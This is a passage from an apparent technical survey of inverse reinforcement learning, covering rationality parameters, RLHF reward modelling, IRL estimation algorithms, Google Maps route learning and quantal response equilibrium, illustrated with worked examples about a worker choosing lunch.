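For myopic agents, the best-fitting β was similar across reward functions, so an estimate from one task carried over to another. For optimistic agents, it varied much more. Very strong optimism or pessimism produced behaviour that no reward function could fit well under the softmax rule. Under extreme myopia (γ = 0.1), many reward functions fit the behaviour almost perfectly, so the observer could not pick out the true one. A good fit and a stable β therefore do not guarantee that the observer finds the right reward.

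### Estimating β and the reward together

If no tasks with known rewards are available, an observer can fix the size of the reward function and estimate β along with the relative weights. Suppose Ana's reward is a weighted sum of kilometres walked and bowls of noodles eaten. The observer can first set β to 1 and fit the weights freely. If this gives −3 per kilometre and 4 per bowl, the weights have a combined length of 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Dividing them by 5 gives −0.6 and 0.8, which have length 1, and raising β to 5 keeps the predicted choices the same.

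The resulting β depends on the units of the features. If the observer measures distance in steps of 100 metres, the free weights become −0.3 and 4, and their length is 4.01. Ana's rationality level has dropped from 5 to about 4 only because the unit changed. β is therefore useful within one model but is a poor basis for comparing people across studies.

The Bayesian version puts a prior on both the reward and β. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the possible rewards when fitting β, and Baur and colleagues note that their model could infer its noise parameters under plausible priors. If the data determine only the product of β and the reward's scale, the separate estimates of each depend on these priors.

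A person's β values in two situations can be compared without normalisation if the reward is the same in both, because its scale cancels from their ratio. For example, if lunch matters equally to Ana in the morning and the evening, an observer can learn that her β is three times as high in the morning.

### Different kinds of feedback

People also reveal their preferences by comparing options, correcting a robot or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that an observer can treat all of these as noisy choices based on reward. The observer specifies the options the person could have chosen, links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, and applies the softmax rule to the rewards of those behaviours. The options are often implicit, since someone who pushes a robot's arm away does not consider a list of alternative pushes.

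For example, a robot plans three steps that would earn 1, 1 and −3, for running totals of 1, 2 and −1. A person who can see the plan chooses when to press the emergency stop. With β = 1, they stop the robot after the second step 71% of the time and let it finish 4% of the time. Stopping it after the second step is evidence that the third is bad, even though the robot never takes it.

The conclusion depends on which options we assume the person had and on whether they look ahead. If they could have redirected the robot but switched it off instead, they may think no available route is acceptable. Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who reacts to what the robot has already done and becomes more likely to stop it as its mistakes add up. Their formula for stops is not a softmax over stopping times, so one choice rule doesn't have to cover every kind of feedback.

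When there are only two options, the softmax rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to their choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its original behaviour.

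The trade-off between β and reward scale reappears at this last stage. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/c), up to normalisation, where c sets the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. Only the ratio of the reward's scale to c affects the result, and Pitis points out that developers who tune the two separately search the same policies repeatedly.

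Careless raters can also weaken training this way. Suppose the developers assume β = 1. If raters pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, the reward model scores it 2.2 higher than the other. If the raters are tired and pick it only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.4. With the same penalty, training then moves the log-odds between the answers less than a fifth as far, even though the better answer is just as good.

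There is no reason to expect the same β for every kind of feedback. For example, steering a robot through an obstacle course is harder than saying which of two recorded runs was better. But according to Ghosal and colleagues, most earlier work left β at 1 or used one value for all kinds of feedback.

Their simulations showed that β also affects which kind of feedback is worth requesting. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when people were very noisy, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of trajectories, and a very noisy person will probably pick one that reveals little. With a comparison, the observer can select two trajectories that are both relevant to what they want to learn. This is evidence against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations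 and then refining the learned reward with comparisons.

An observer who requests feedback uses β twice, first to choose the question and then to interpret the answer. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference, because an observer who assumed β was always 1 underrated comparisons. When demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the assumed β was too high for every kind, using the correct values to interpret answers mattered more than using them to choose questions.

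Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. The researchers tried to recover each reward using a value of β estimated from the other four. For demonstrations, estimating β gave better results than assuming it was 1. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in general, and the researchers designed the task to make demonstrations harder than comparisons.

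### Adjusting β for each person or answer

β can also vary from person to person. If an expert with β = 3 prefers one answer and two novices with β = 1 prefer the other, the expert's judgement outweighs theirs, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. With a single β for everyone, the novices would win. To estimate these differences from choices alone, an observer has to assume that everyone has the same reward. Otherwise the expert might only have stronger feelings. Letting β vary freely between states causes the same difficulty within one person, because carelessness and low stakes then look alike in each state.

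Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's answer. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and an answer with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

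D depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, who was active in political causes as a student. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge should give a low β to people who make this mistake and a high β to those who avoid it. Lowering β for the whole question would also discount the correct answers.

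To test the method, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer to the correct one in a set proportion of comparisons, and trained language models on the results. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly. Before this training, the underlying model answered correctly 42% of the time.

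| Biased to correct preferences | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 to 1 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 to 1 | 2% | 54% |

At a ratio of three to one, fixed values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 did no better than β = 1, because changing β by the same factor for every comparison only rescales the learned reward. The answer that most raters preferred still gets the higher reward.

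Giving each comparison its own β can change which answer gets the higher reward. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead only if its rater's β is more than three times that of each other rater. In the example with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, this ratio is about 20. Because β is never negative, the method can give a biased preference less weight but cannot count it as evidence for the other answer, so it needs some raters who avoid the bias.

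The results also depend heavily on the judge. Compared with training with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where it did little better than chance. Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores where it was consistently wrong, and by choosing θ and k to separate correct from biased preferences in a validation set. Real raters' biases might be harder to detect than simulated ones.

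The method assumes that people's biased answers hide their true preferences. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability determine the correct answer. Where no such standard exists, the judge would have to decide which of a person's preferences to take seriously. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method on the grounds that it reinterprets answers only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally.

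## Algorithms that recover a reward from noisy demonstrations

After choosing an error model and fixing the reward's scale, an observer still has to compute a reward from the recorded choices. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Predicting behaviour from a candidate reward requires solving a planning problem, and a simple search would solve one for every candidate. The families of algorithms differ mainly in how often they solve planning problems and in what they need to know to avoid solving them.

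| Family | Needed besides demonstrations | Main computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling | Prior, transitions | A planning problem per candidate reward | Distribution over rewards |
| Maximum causal entropy | Features, transitions | A planning problem and a forecast per update | Feature weights |
| Nested fixed point | Formula for the reward, transitions | A planning problem per update | Parameters with standard errors |
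| Two-step | Features, estimated choice probabilities and transitions | A few linear systems, solved once | Feature weights |
| Adversarial | An environment or simulator to practise in | Reinforcement learning against a classifier | Neural-network reward |
| Classification and regression | A known reward, such as an anchor action's | One classifier and repeated regressions | Flexible reward function |

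### Bayesian sampling

Ramachandran and Amir's method starts from a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded choices under softmax on optimal Q-values. There are too many possible rewards to score them all, so the method draws a sample by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability:

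1. Start with any reward function and compute its optimal Q-values.
2. Change the reward slightly at random and compute the new Q-values.
3. Divide the new reward's prior times likelihood by the old one's. If the ratio is above 1, move to the new reward. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early steps and keep the rest as the sample.

Suppose an observer of Ana's 30 lunches knows everything except how much she likes noodles, assumes β = 2, and initially considers every value equally plausible. If the walk is at 10 and the next proposed value is 9, the observed lunches are 0.22 times as probable under 9 as under 10, so the walk moves to 9 22% of the time. In the long run, 95% of the values it visits lie between 9.0 and 12.5.

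The best single estimate is 10.0, but the range can change what an assistant should do. Suppose the canteen announces a special worth 7 to Ana, which gives going there a Q-value of 6.3. With noodles at 10.0, the walk is worth 6.2, so an assistant that used only the best estimate would send her to the canteen. But the posterior gives a 54% chance that she would be better off with noodles, so the assistant should ask her. Bajgar and colleagues similarly use posterior uncertainty to choose the situation in which the observer would learn most from the next demonstration. They also use it to find policies that avoid bad results under any plausible reward.

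A posterior also shows how much uncertainty remains after the demonstrations. Demonstrations cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. Reporting only the most probable reward hides this dependence. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to reporting the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

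The drawback of sampling is that step 2 requires solving a planning problem every time. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to infer a distribution over optimal Q-values first, then computing the reward from them. That computation takes a single step, because the reward is the Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state. The network also has to learn how the Q-values vary together, because choices reveal only the differences between them. The method relies on several approximations, such as treating the maximum of several normal variables as normal. It was the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels, which it did in two Atari games.

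### Matching feature counts

The usual method for fitting the maximum causal entropy model adjusts feature weights step by step to increase the likelihood of the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weight θₖ on feature k, and β = 1, then the log-probability of choosing action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s).

A small increase in θₖ raises Q(s, a) in proportion to the amount of feature k the agent expects to collect from now on if it takes action a. It raises V(s) in proportion to the amount the agent expects before choosing an action, because the derivative of a log-sum-exp is the softmax-weighted average of its arguments' derivatives. The gradient for one choice is therefore the expected amount after choosing minus the expected amount before.

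When the observer adds up these differences along a trajectory, most of the terms cancel. The expected count after one choice consists of what the agent collects at that step plus the expected count before the next choice, which the next term subtracts. What remains is

gradient for θₖ = observed count of feature k − expected count of feature k

With chance events the cancellation holds on average, and with discounting the observer must also discount each step's term.

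Suppose the current weights predict that Ana will walk to the noodle shop on 24 of the 30 days, but she walks there on 29. The gradient is +5 for walks and −5 for canteen meals. If the shop was open on 23 of those walks and the model predicted 19 bowls of noodles, the gradient for bowls is +4. The algorithm therefore raises the weights on both noodles and walking, although Ana dislikes walking. Since she always walks to get noodles, we cannot tell from the counts which of the two attracts her.

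Each update has three parts:

1. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, which gives the policy.
2. The forward pass starts with the probabilities of the initial states and uses the policy and transitions to work out how often the agent will reach each state and take each action. Multiplying these frequencies by the features gives the expected counts.
3. The algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction of its gradient, and stops when the expected counts match the observed ones.

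The backward and forward passes need known transitions and a list of all the states. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method for robots with continuous movements, replaces the expected counts with averages over sampled trajectories. It reweights the samples because they come from a policy that is not yet optimal, and it runs only a few steps of reinforcement learning between updates. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, apply a similar likelihood to written answers, treating the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. They note that this requires a complete list of possible answers, which is a strong assumption for text.

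### Nested fixed point and two-step estimators

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which he used for the bus engines, also solves a planning problem repeatedly inside a search. The outer loop tries different reward parameters, and for each set the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the likelihood of the data. The observer can then use standard statistical theory to calculate standard errors for the parameters. The inner loop usually relies on Newton's method, which needs few iterations, but the work in each iteration grows with the cube of the number of states.

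Hotz and Miller's two-step method avoids the inner loop. It relies on the fact that the demonstrator has already solved the planning problem, so the records show how they will choose later:

1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state from the data, along with the transitions.
2. Use these estimates to calculate how much of each feature the demonstrator can expect to collect after each action, and how much the entropy bonus from later choices is worth. Then fit the weights by ordinary softmax regression.

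At her desk, Ana can expect one walk and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 discounted bowls of noodles if she sets off for the shop, or 0.9 canteen meals if she goes downstairs. These numbers don't depend on how much she likes anything, so the observer calculates them only once. With K features, step 2 requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations.

However, errors in the first step carry over into the second. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by using the fitted weights to update the choice probabilities and then repeating the second step. Rawat and Rust explain that if the repetitions converge, they give the same result as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the choice data, usually with less computation.

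### Learning a reward from a discriminator

Adversarial methods need no explicit model of the transitions, but the learner must be able to interact with the environment. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state–action pairs from the learner's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and using reinforcement learning to make the learner's pairs harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's.

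This produces good imitators but not a usable reward. If the imitation is perfect, the optimal discriminator gives every pair a probability of ½, whatever the demonstrator wants. Before then, its output depends on how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state, and therefore on the training environment's transitions.

Fu, Luo and Levine changed the discriminator in 2018 so that it contains a reward. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

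D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], where f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's policy, and g and h are neural networks. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is ½, so exp(f) must equal π(a | s). The discriminator has then learned the log-policy reward, which fails in new environments. The network h is meant to absorb the potential shaping in f so that the reward g transfers.

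The data do not determine how to divide f between g and h, so the transfer guarantee requires restrictions. The transitions must be deterministic, the true reward must depend only on the state, and the designer must restrict g to depend only on the state too. The states must also be connected in a way that rules out ambiguities like the one on the chessboard. Under these conditions, g equals the true reward up to a constant. Ana's lunch break violates the first two conditions, since whether the shop is open is random and her dislike of walking makes her reward depend on her action.

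Fu and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated four-legged "ant". After they disabled two of its legs, a policy from the older adversarial method failed completely, but an agent retrained with the learned reward found a new way to crawl.

In economic applications, rewards usually depend on actions, so economists again need a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who assumed that a reader who quits gets zero reward from then on. This assumption fixes the potentials, which determines the reward for reading on. Their simulations suggested that publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and giving away the weaker ones.

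### Classification and a few regressions

Newer estimators need neither a repeated planning problem nor a simulator. The idea of using classification is older. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method by Klein and colleagues that trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions and uses its scores as Q-values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) combines a classifier with the identification results from econometrics. The observer must already know the average reward g(s) in each state under some reference policy, which could be one that always takes an anchor action. With β = 1, the steps are:

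1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. For every recorded step, calculate log π(a | s) − g(s) plus γ times the average Q-value of the next state under the reference policy, starting with Q-values of zero.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these numbers from the state and action. Its predictions are the new Q-values. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle.
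4. The reward for an action is its Q-value, minus the state's average Q-value under the reference policy, plus g(s).

The reference policy is fixed, so no step searches for the best action. The regressions average over the recorded next states, so the observer doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities. Ana's β is 2, so we divide the log-probabilities by 2. With the same anchors as before, the Q-values at her desk are −6.22 for the canteen and −7.22 for the walk. The canteen is the anchor, with a reward of 0, so the walk's reward is −7.22 + 6.22 = −1, which is correct.

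In simulations, the method beat DeepPQR, a 2020 estimator that estimates part of its answer using only the steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rarely taken anchor action, its mean squared error on the rewards was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while the new method's error stayed below 0.5.

The method's error bound grows when some actions are very rare, because a small error in a tiny probability can cause a large error in its logarithm. Programmers often guard against this by setting a minimum probability, but that changes the estimated rewards. If the minimum is one in 1,000, far above the probability that Ana turns back from an open noodle shop, the estimated reward is 3.5 instead of 10 for the noodles and +3.7 instead of −1 for the walk, so the observer would wrongly conclude that she goes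 largely for the walk itself.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit everything at once. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, looks for Q-values that predict the recorded choices and also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for an anchor action. Chance events make the obvious test of this equation unreliable. That test takes the squared difference between each Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next recorded state, which is large even for correct Q-values when the next state depends on chance. If the walk were the anchor, for example, the next state would be worth 10 or 0, and correct Q-values would have an average squared error of 13 instead of 0.

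GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, then uses that prediction to estimate and subtract this extra variance. It alternates between updating the two networks and computes the reward as the Q-value minus γ times the second network's prediction. Kang and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the correct Q-values, up to sampling error, if the networks can represent them and satisfy certain technical conditions. GLADIUS matched or beat the alternatives in tests on Rust's bus problem and a version with many more state variables.

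They also show why imitation is easier. Every exact solution to their problem predicts the demonstrator's choices as well as possible, but many sets of Q-values predict those choices equally well while violating the Bellman equation. They recommend plain imitation for reproducing behaviour in the same environment.

### Confidence intervals

Flexible estimators such as neural networks smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can shrink with sample size too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Classical econometric methods provide intervals, but they assume a formula for the reward that may be wrong.

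van der Laan and colleagues keep the flexible estimates and correct the final answer. The observer first chooses a quantity of interest, such as how much better one policy is than another. They estimate the choice probabilities and transitions by machine learning, and use them to calculate the quantity. They then work out how sensitive the result is to errors in each estimate, and use the prediction errors in the data to remove the main part of the bias. With enough data, what remains behaves like ordinary sampling noise, so the usual confidence intervals apply.

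The theory requires every action to have a probability above some minimum and the machine-learning estimates to improve fast enough. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for error from a wrong anchor.

### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues' work on Pittsburgh taxi drivers was an early success in learning rewards from real routes. Rawat and Rust write that it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the test paths. That figure is probably the average overlap between predicted and actual routes, because only about half of the predictions closely matched the driver's route.

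*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system trained on 110 million trips over a road network with 200 million states. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. The reward function has 360 million parameters. Most of them are separate corrections for individual road segments, which the system adds to a neural network's score for features such as travel time, distance and road type. To make training manageable, Google's researchers divided the world into regions with separate reward models and merged road segments that offered drivers no choice.

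Their algorithm also combines error models by assuming that drivers choose noisily among all routes for the next H steps and expect to follow the best route after that. With H = 1, this is softmax on optimal Q-values, and with unlimited H it is the maximum entropy model. H = 10 worked best and also made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may weigh many routes for the nearby part of a journey and simplify the rest.

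The improvement of 16 to 24% is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Exact matches rose from 43% to 50% for driving worldwide, and from 45% to 56% for mopeds and other two-wheelers in the test regions.

The choice of error model contributed little to this gain. With the same detailed reward function, the driving results in the nine test metropolitan areas were 49.9% for softmax on optimal Q-values, 50.1% for maximum entropy and 50.3% for the combined model. With a simple linear reward, the combined model reached only 45.5%. Accurate route predictions are therefore weak evidence about which error model is right.

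### Good routes and drivers' values

These predictions are also weak evidence that the learned reward is what drivers value. One reason is potential shaping. If the model adds the equivalent of five minutes to every road into a junction and subtracts five minutes from every road out, its recommendations stay the same until a city builds a new road out of the junction. That road won't have the five-minute discount, so routes that use it will look five minutes too slow. The system penalises large corrections to individual segments, which makes extreme cases less likely, but the trip data cannot rule them out.

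The trips come from people who had navigation switched on. Some were presumably following the app's directions, so the data would partly reflect what earlier software recommended. A driver who avoids a street because they dislike it also leaves the same record as one who has never heard of it. Google's researchers removed poor-quality trips but acknowledge that the system will still learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

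Some of the learned rewards reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward to cancel the penalty for private roads. This improved the recommendations, but if someone corrected the map without retraining the model, the penalty would disappear and the bonus would remain. The system could then start sending drivers out of their way to pass through the gate.

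## Quantal response equilibrium and rewards in games

So far, the demonstrator has acted alone. But if a queue forms at the noodle shop, the value of Ana's walk depends on how many colleagues go there too. They also make mistakes, so she has to respond to what they actually do, not to what perfect decision-makers would do. Her mistakes affect them in turn.

Game theorists model such situations as games, in which each player's payoff (their reward) depends on everyone's actions. In the game below, Row is like a goalkeeper who wants to dive the way the ball goes, and Column is like a kicker who wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way.

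| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | Row 4, Column 0 | Row 0, Column 1 |
| Row plays Down | Row 0, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, every player responds perfectly to the others. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium here, because the loser would always want to switch. Both players must therefore randomise. Row is willing to randomise only if Up and Down are worth the same on average, which requires Column to play Left 20% of the time (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). By the same reasoning, Row must play Up 50% of the time.

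### Noisy players who respond to each other

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced perfect responses with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player applies a quantal response function to the expected payoffs of their actions, and those payoffs depend on the other players' equally noisy behaviour. If p is the probability of Left and q the probability of Up, Up is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 more than Down, and Left is worth 1 − 2q more than Right. With the softmax rule, the equilibrium conditions are

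q = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(5p − 1))]

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(1 − 2q))]

Each probability depends on the other, so the equilibrium is a fixed point, a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations at once. For β = 1, we can find it by starting with Column playing Left half the time. Row responds by playing Up 82% of the time. Column then plays Left 35% of the time, Row plays Up 68%, Column plays Left 41%, and so on. The changes shrink until Row plays Up 72% of the time and Column plays Left 39%.

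| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

Row's behaviour alone does not show how rational the players are, because Row plays Up about as often at β = 1 as at β = 2.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. With softmax errors, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and in almost all games this process selects one Nash equilibrium even if there are several. However, players may not be able to reach a quantal response equilibrium by adjusting to each other. In this game, the back-and-forth above settles only if β is below about 1.5, and at higher values the swings grow. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) suggests that this instability may limit how precisely players can learn to respond in some games.

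### What an observer would infer

If an observer sees this game played at β = 1, knows every payoff except Row's prize at Up–Left, and assumes Nash play, they have to infer the prize from Column's behaviour, because Column is supposed to keep Row indifferent. The prize times 0.39 must equal 0.61, so the observer concludes that it is 1.6, when it is really 4. If Column's payoff at Up–Right were the unknown instead, the observer would infer 0.39 rather than 1, and would wrongly think that Column cares much less about winning there than at the other corner where Column wins.

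An observer who assumes softmax play and knows β can recover the prize from Row's choices. Once the observer has Column's frequencies, Row's problem is an ordinary softmax choice between two options. The log-odds of Up are 0.94, which must equal the prize times 0.39, minus 0.61. This gives the correct prize of 4.

The two theories also make different predictions when the prize changes. If it rises from 4 to 9, a Nash player in Row's position still plays Up half the time, because that keeps Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. In a quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, Row goes from playing Up 72% of the time to 89%. Economists call this increase an own-payoff effect.

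### Laboratory evidence

Jack Ochs tested this game in 1995 with prizes of 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) report in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* that people in Row's position played Up more often when the prize was larger, as quantal response equilibrium predicts. But the effect was smaller than the fitted softmax model implied.

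In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran similar games with payoffs in cents. The table shows results averaged over sessions of 12 people.

| Row's prize at Up–Left | Row's payoff at Down–Right | Column's payoff for winning | Sessions | Nash: Up, Left | Observed: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50%, 20% | 55%, 33% |
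| 90 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 50%, 10% | 64%, 23% |
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 50%, 10% | 63%, 25% |
| 360 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 50%, 10% | 59%, 26% |

The first row is weak evidence, because Up was played 46% of the time in one session and 64% in the other. The last two rows test whether β stays fixed. Multiplying Row's payoffs by four should have the same effect as multiplying Row's β by four, but behaviour hardly changed. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size, and got a significantly better fit by letting players differ in how noisy they are.

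These results also show that payoffs inferred from play can be inaccurate. An observer who assumed Nash play would infer a prize of 34 cents from the second row, instead of 90. An observer who assumed softmax play, estimated β from Column's choices and applied it to Row would do only slightly better, inferring a prize of 40 cents.

Goeree and colleagues explain the gap by risk aversion. They give a payment of x a utility of x^(1 − r) and estimate r at 0.43 for these games. Ninety cents is then worth only 3.5 times as much to Row as ten cents, so the two observers' estimates are close to Row's utility, though they badly underestimate the money. Noise is still needed to explain the data, since with risk aversion alone Row would play Up half the time.

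They tested this explanation with a game in which each player chose between a safe action, which paid 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, which paid 10 or 370. If players care only about expected money, Column takes the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium. Of the 68 participants, 34 played as Column. These players took the risky action 35% of the time, and the safe action was more popular in all six sessions.

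| Games | Risk aversion r | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs | 0.42 | 100 |
| Safe and risky actions | 0.44 | 7 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber | 0.43 | 24 |

Risk aversion was almost the same in all three sets of games, while β varied by a factor of 15. Goeree and colleagues suspect that β varied because the experiments differed in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Some of the variation may therefore come from the units of payoff, but an observer could not have taken β from one experiment and used it in another.

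This problem is common. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that researchers typically estimate a new β for each version of a game. One exception is Capra and colleagues' 1999 study of the traveller's dilemma, where a single error distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. In other studies, the best-fitting distribution changed with the stakes or as players gained experience.

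One possible remedy is to make the odds between two actions depend on the ratio of their payoffs instead of the difference. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which choices did not become less variable as stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. A ratio rule fitted those choices better because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the choice probabilities it predicts.

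Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players correctly anticipate each other's behaviour, which is most doubtful when they are new to a game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) analysed over 90,000 first-time decisions in more than 2,400 games. It found systematic patterns that existing models do not capture, and the way people departed from Nash play depended on the game. In the experiments of *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009), errors did vary with payoffs, but in some games people also expected their opponents to be less sophisticated than themselves.

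A player's wrong beliefs can distort the inferred payoffs even if the observer has the right β. In the original game with β = 1, suppose Row thinks Column plays Left half the time, and Column knows Row thinks this. Row then plays Up 82% of the time and Column plays Left 35% of the time. An observer who assumes that Row knows Column's real frequencies would infer a prize of 6.2 instead of 4.

### Can the model explain anything?

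Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any data from any single game unless the researcher restricts the errors enough, so a good fit alone is little evidence for the theory. Their result holds even if the researcher assumes that the errors average zero and are either independent across actions or identically distributed, but not both.

Goeree and colleagues give an example with one player and two options, worth 1 and 2. The player values the better option correctly, but overestimates the worse one by 2 90% of the time and underestimates it by 18 the rest of the time. These errors average zero, yet the player picks the worse option 90% of the time. A researcher could produce any other frequency by assuming a different error distribution.

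If any behaviour is compatible with any payoffs, an observer who doesn't know the payoffs can't learn anything about them from behaviour in a single game. Softmax avoids this only because it fixes the shape of the error distribution in advance, and even then the restriction can be weak. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player in which softmax makes one action very rare once β is high enough. A researcher can then adjust β to fit almost any split between the other two, as long as a particular one of them is at least as common as the other.

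Goeree and colleagues, replying to an earlier draft, proposed restricting behaviour instead of the error distribution. A regular quantal response function satisfies four axioms:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, makes it more likely.
- Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

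These axioms rule out most behaviour in the original game. Row must play Up at least half the time, and Column must play Left between 20% and 50% of the time, which leaves 15% of all possible combinations. In the McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber experiments, the corresponding regions cover 15 to 20% of the combinations, and 15 of the 16 sessions fall inside them. The theory can also fail, as it does in the game with safe and risky actions, at least if payoffs are measured in money.

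An observer who accepts only these axioms can still infer a lower bound on the prize. Row plays Up more often than Down, so Up must have the higher expected payoff. The prize times 0.39 must therefore exceed 0.61, which means the prize is more than about 1.6, the Nash observer's estimate. The true value of 4 satisfies this bound.

The fourth axiom can fail if some actions are harder to evaluate than others. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and only the estimate of the first has a large error, with a variance of 10. A person then picks the first about 26% of the time and almost never picks the second. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but know of no systematic evidence of it. Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across several games, assuming the same error distribution in each. This gives testable predictions, but the assumption is questionable if errors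 grow with the stakes.

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis later proposed M equilibrium, which drops both the error distribution and the requirement of correct beliefs. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs need only rank the opponents' actions in the same order as the opponents' real behaviour. M equilibrium predicts a set of outcomes instead of a point. In the original game, this set is the same 15% region, but Row can hold any belief in which Column plays Left more than 20% of the time. The lower bound on Row's prize therefore still holds even if Row misjudges Column.

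### Learning payoffs from play

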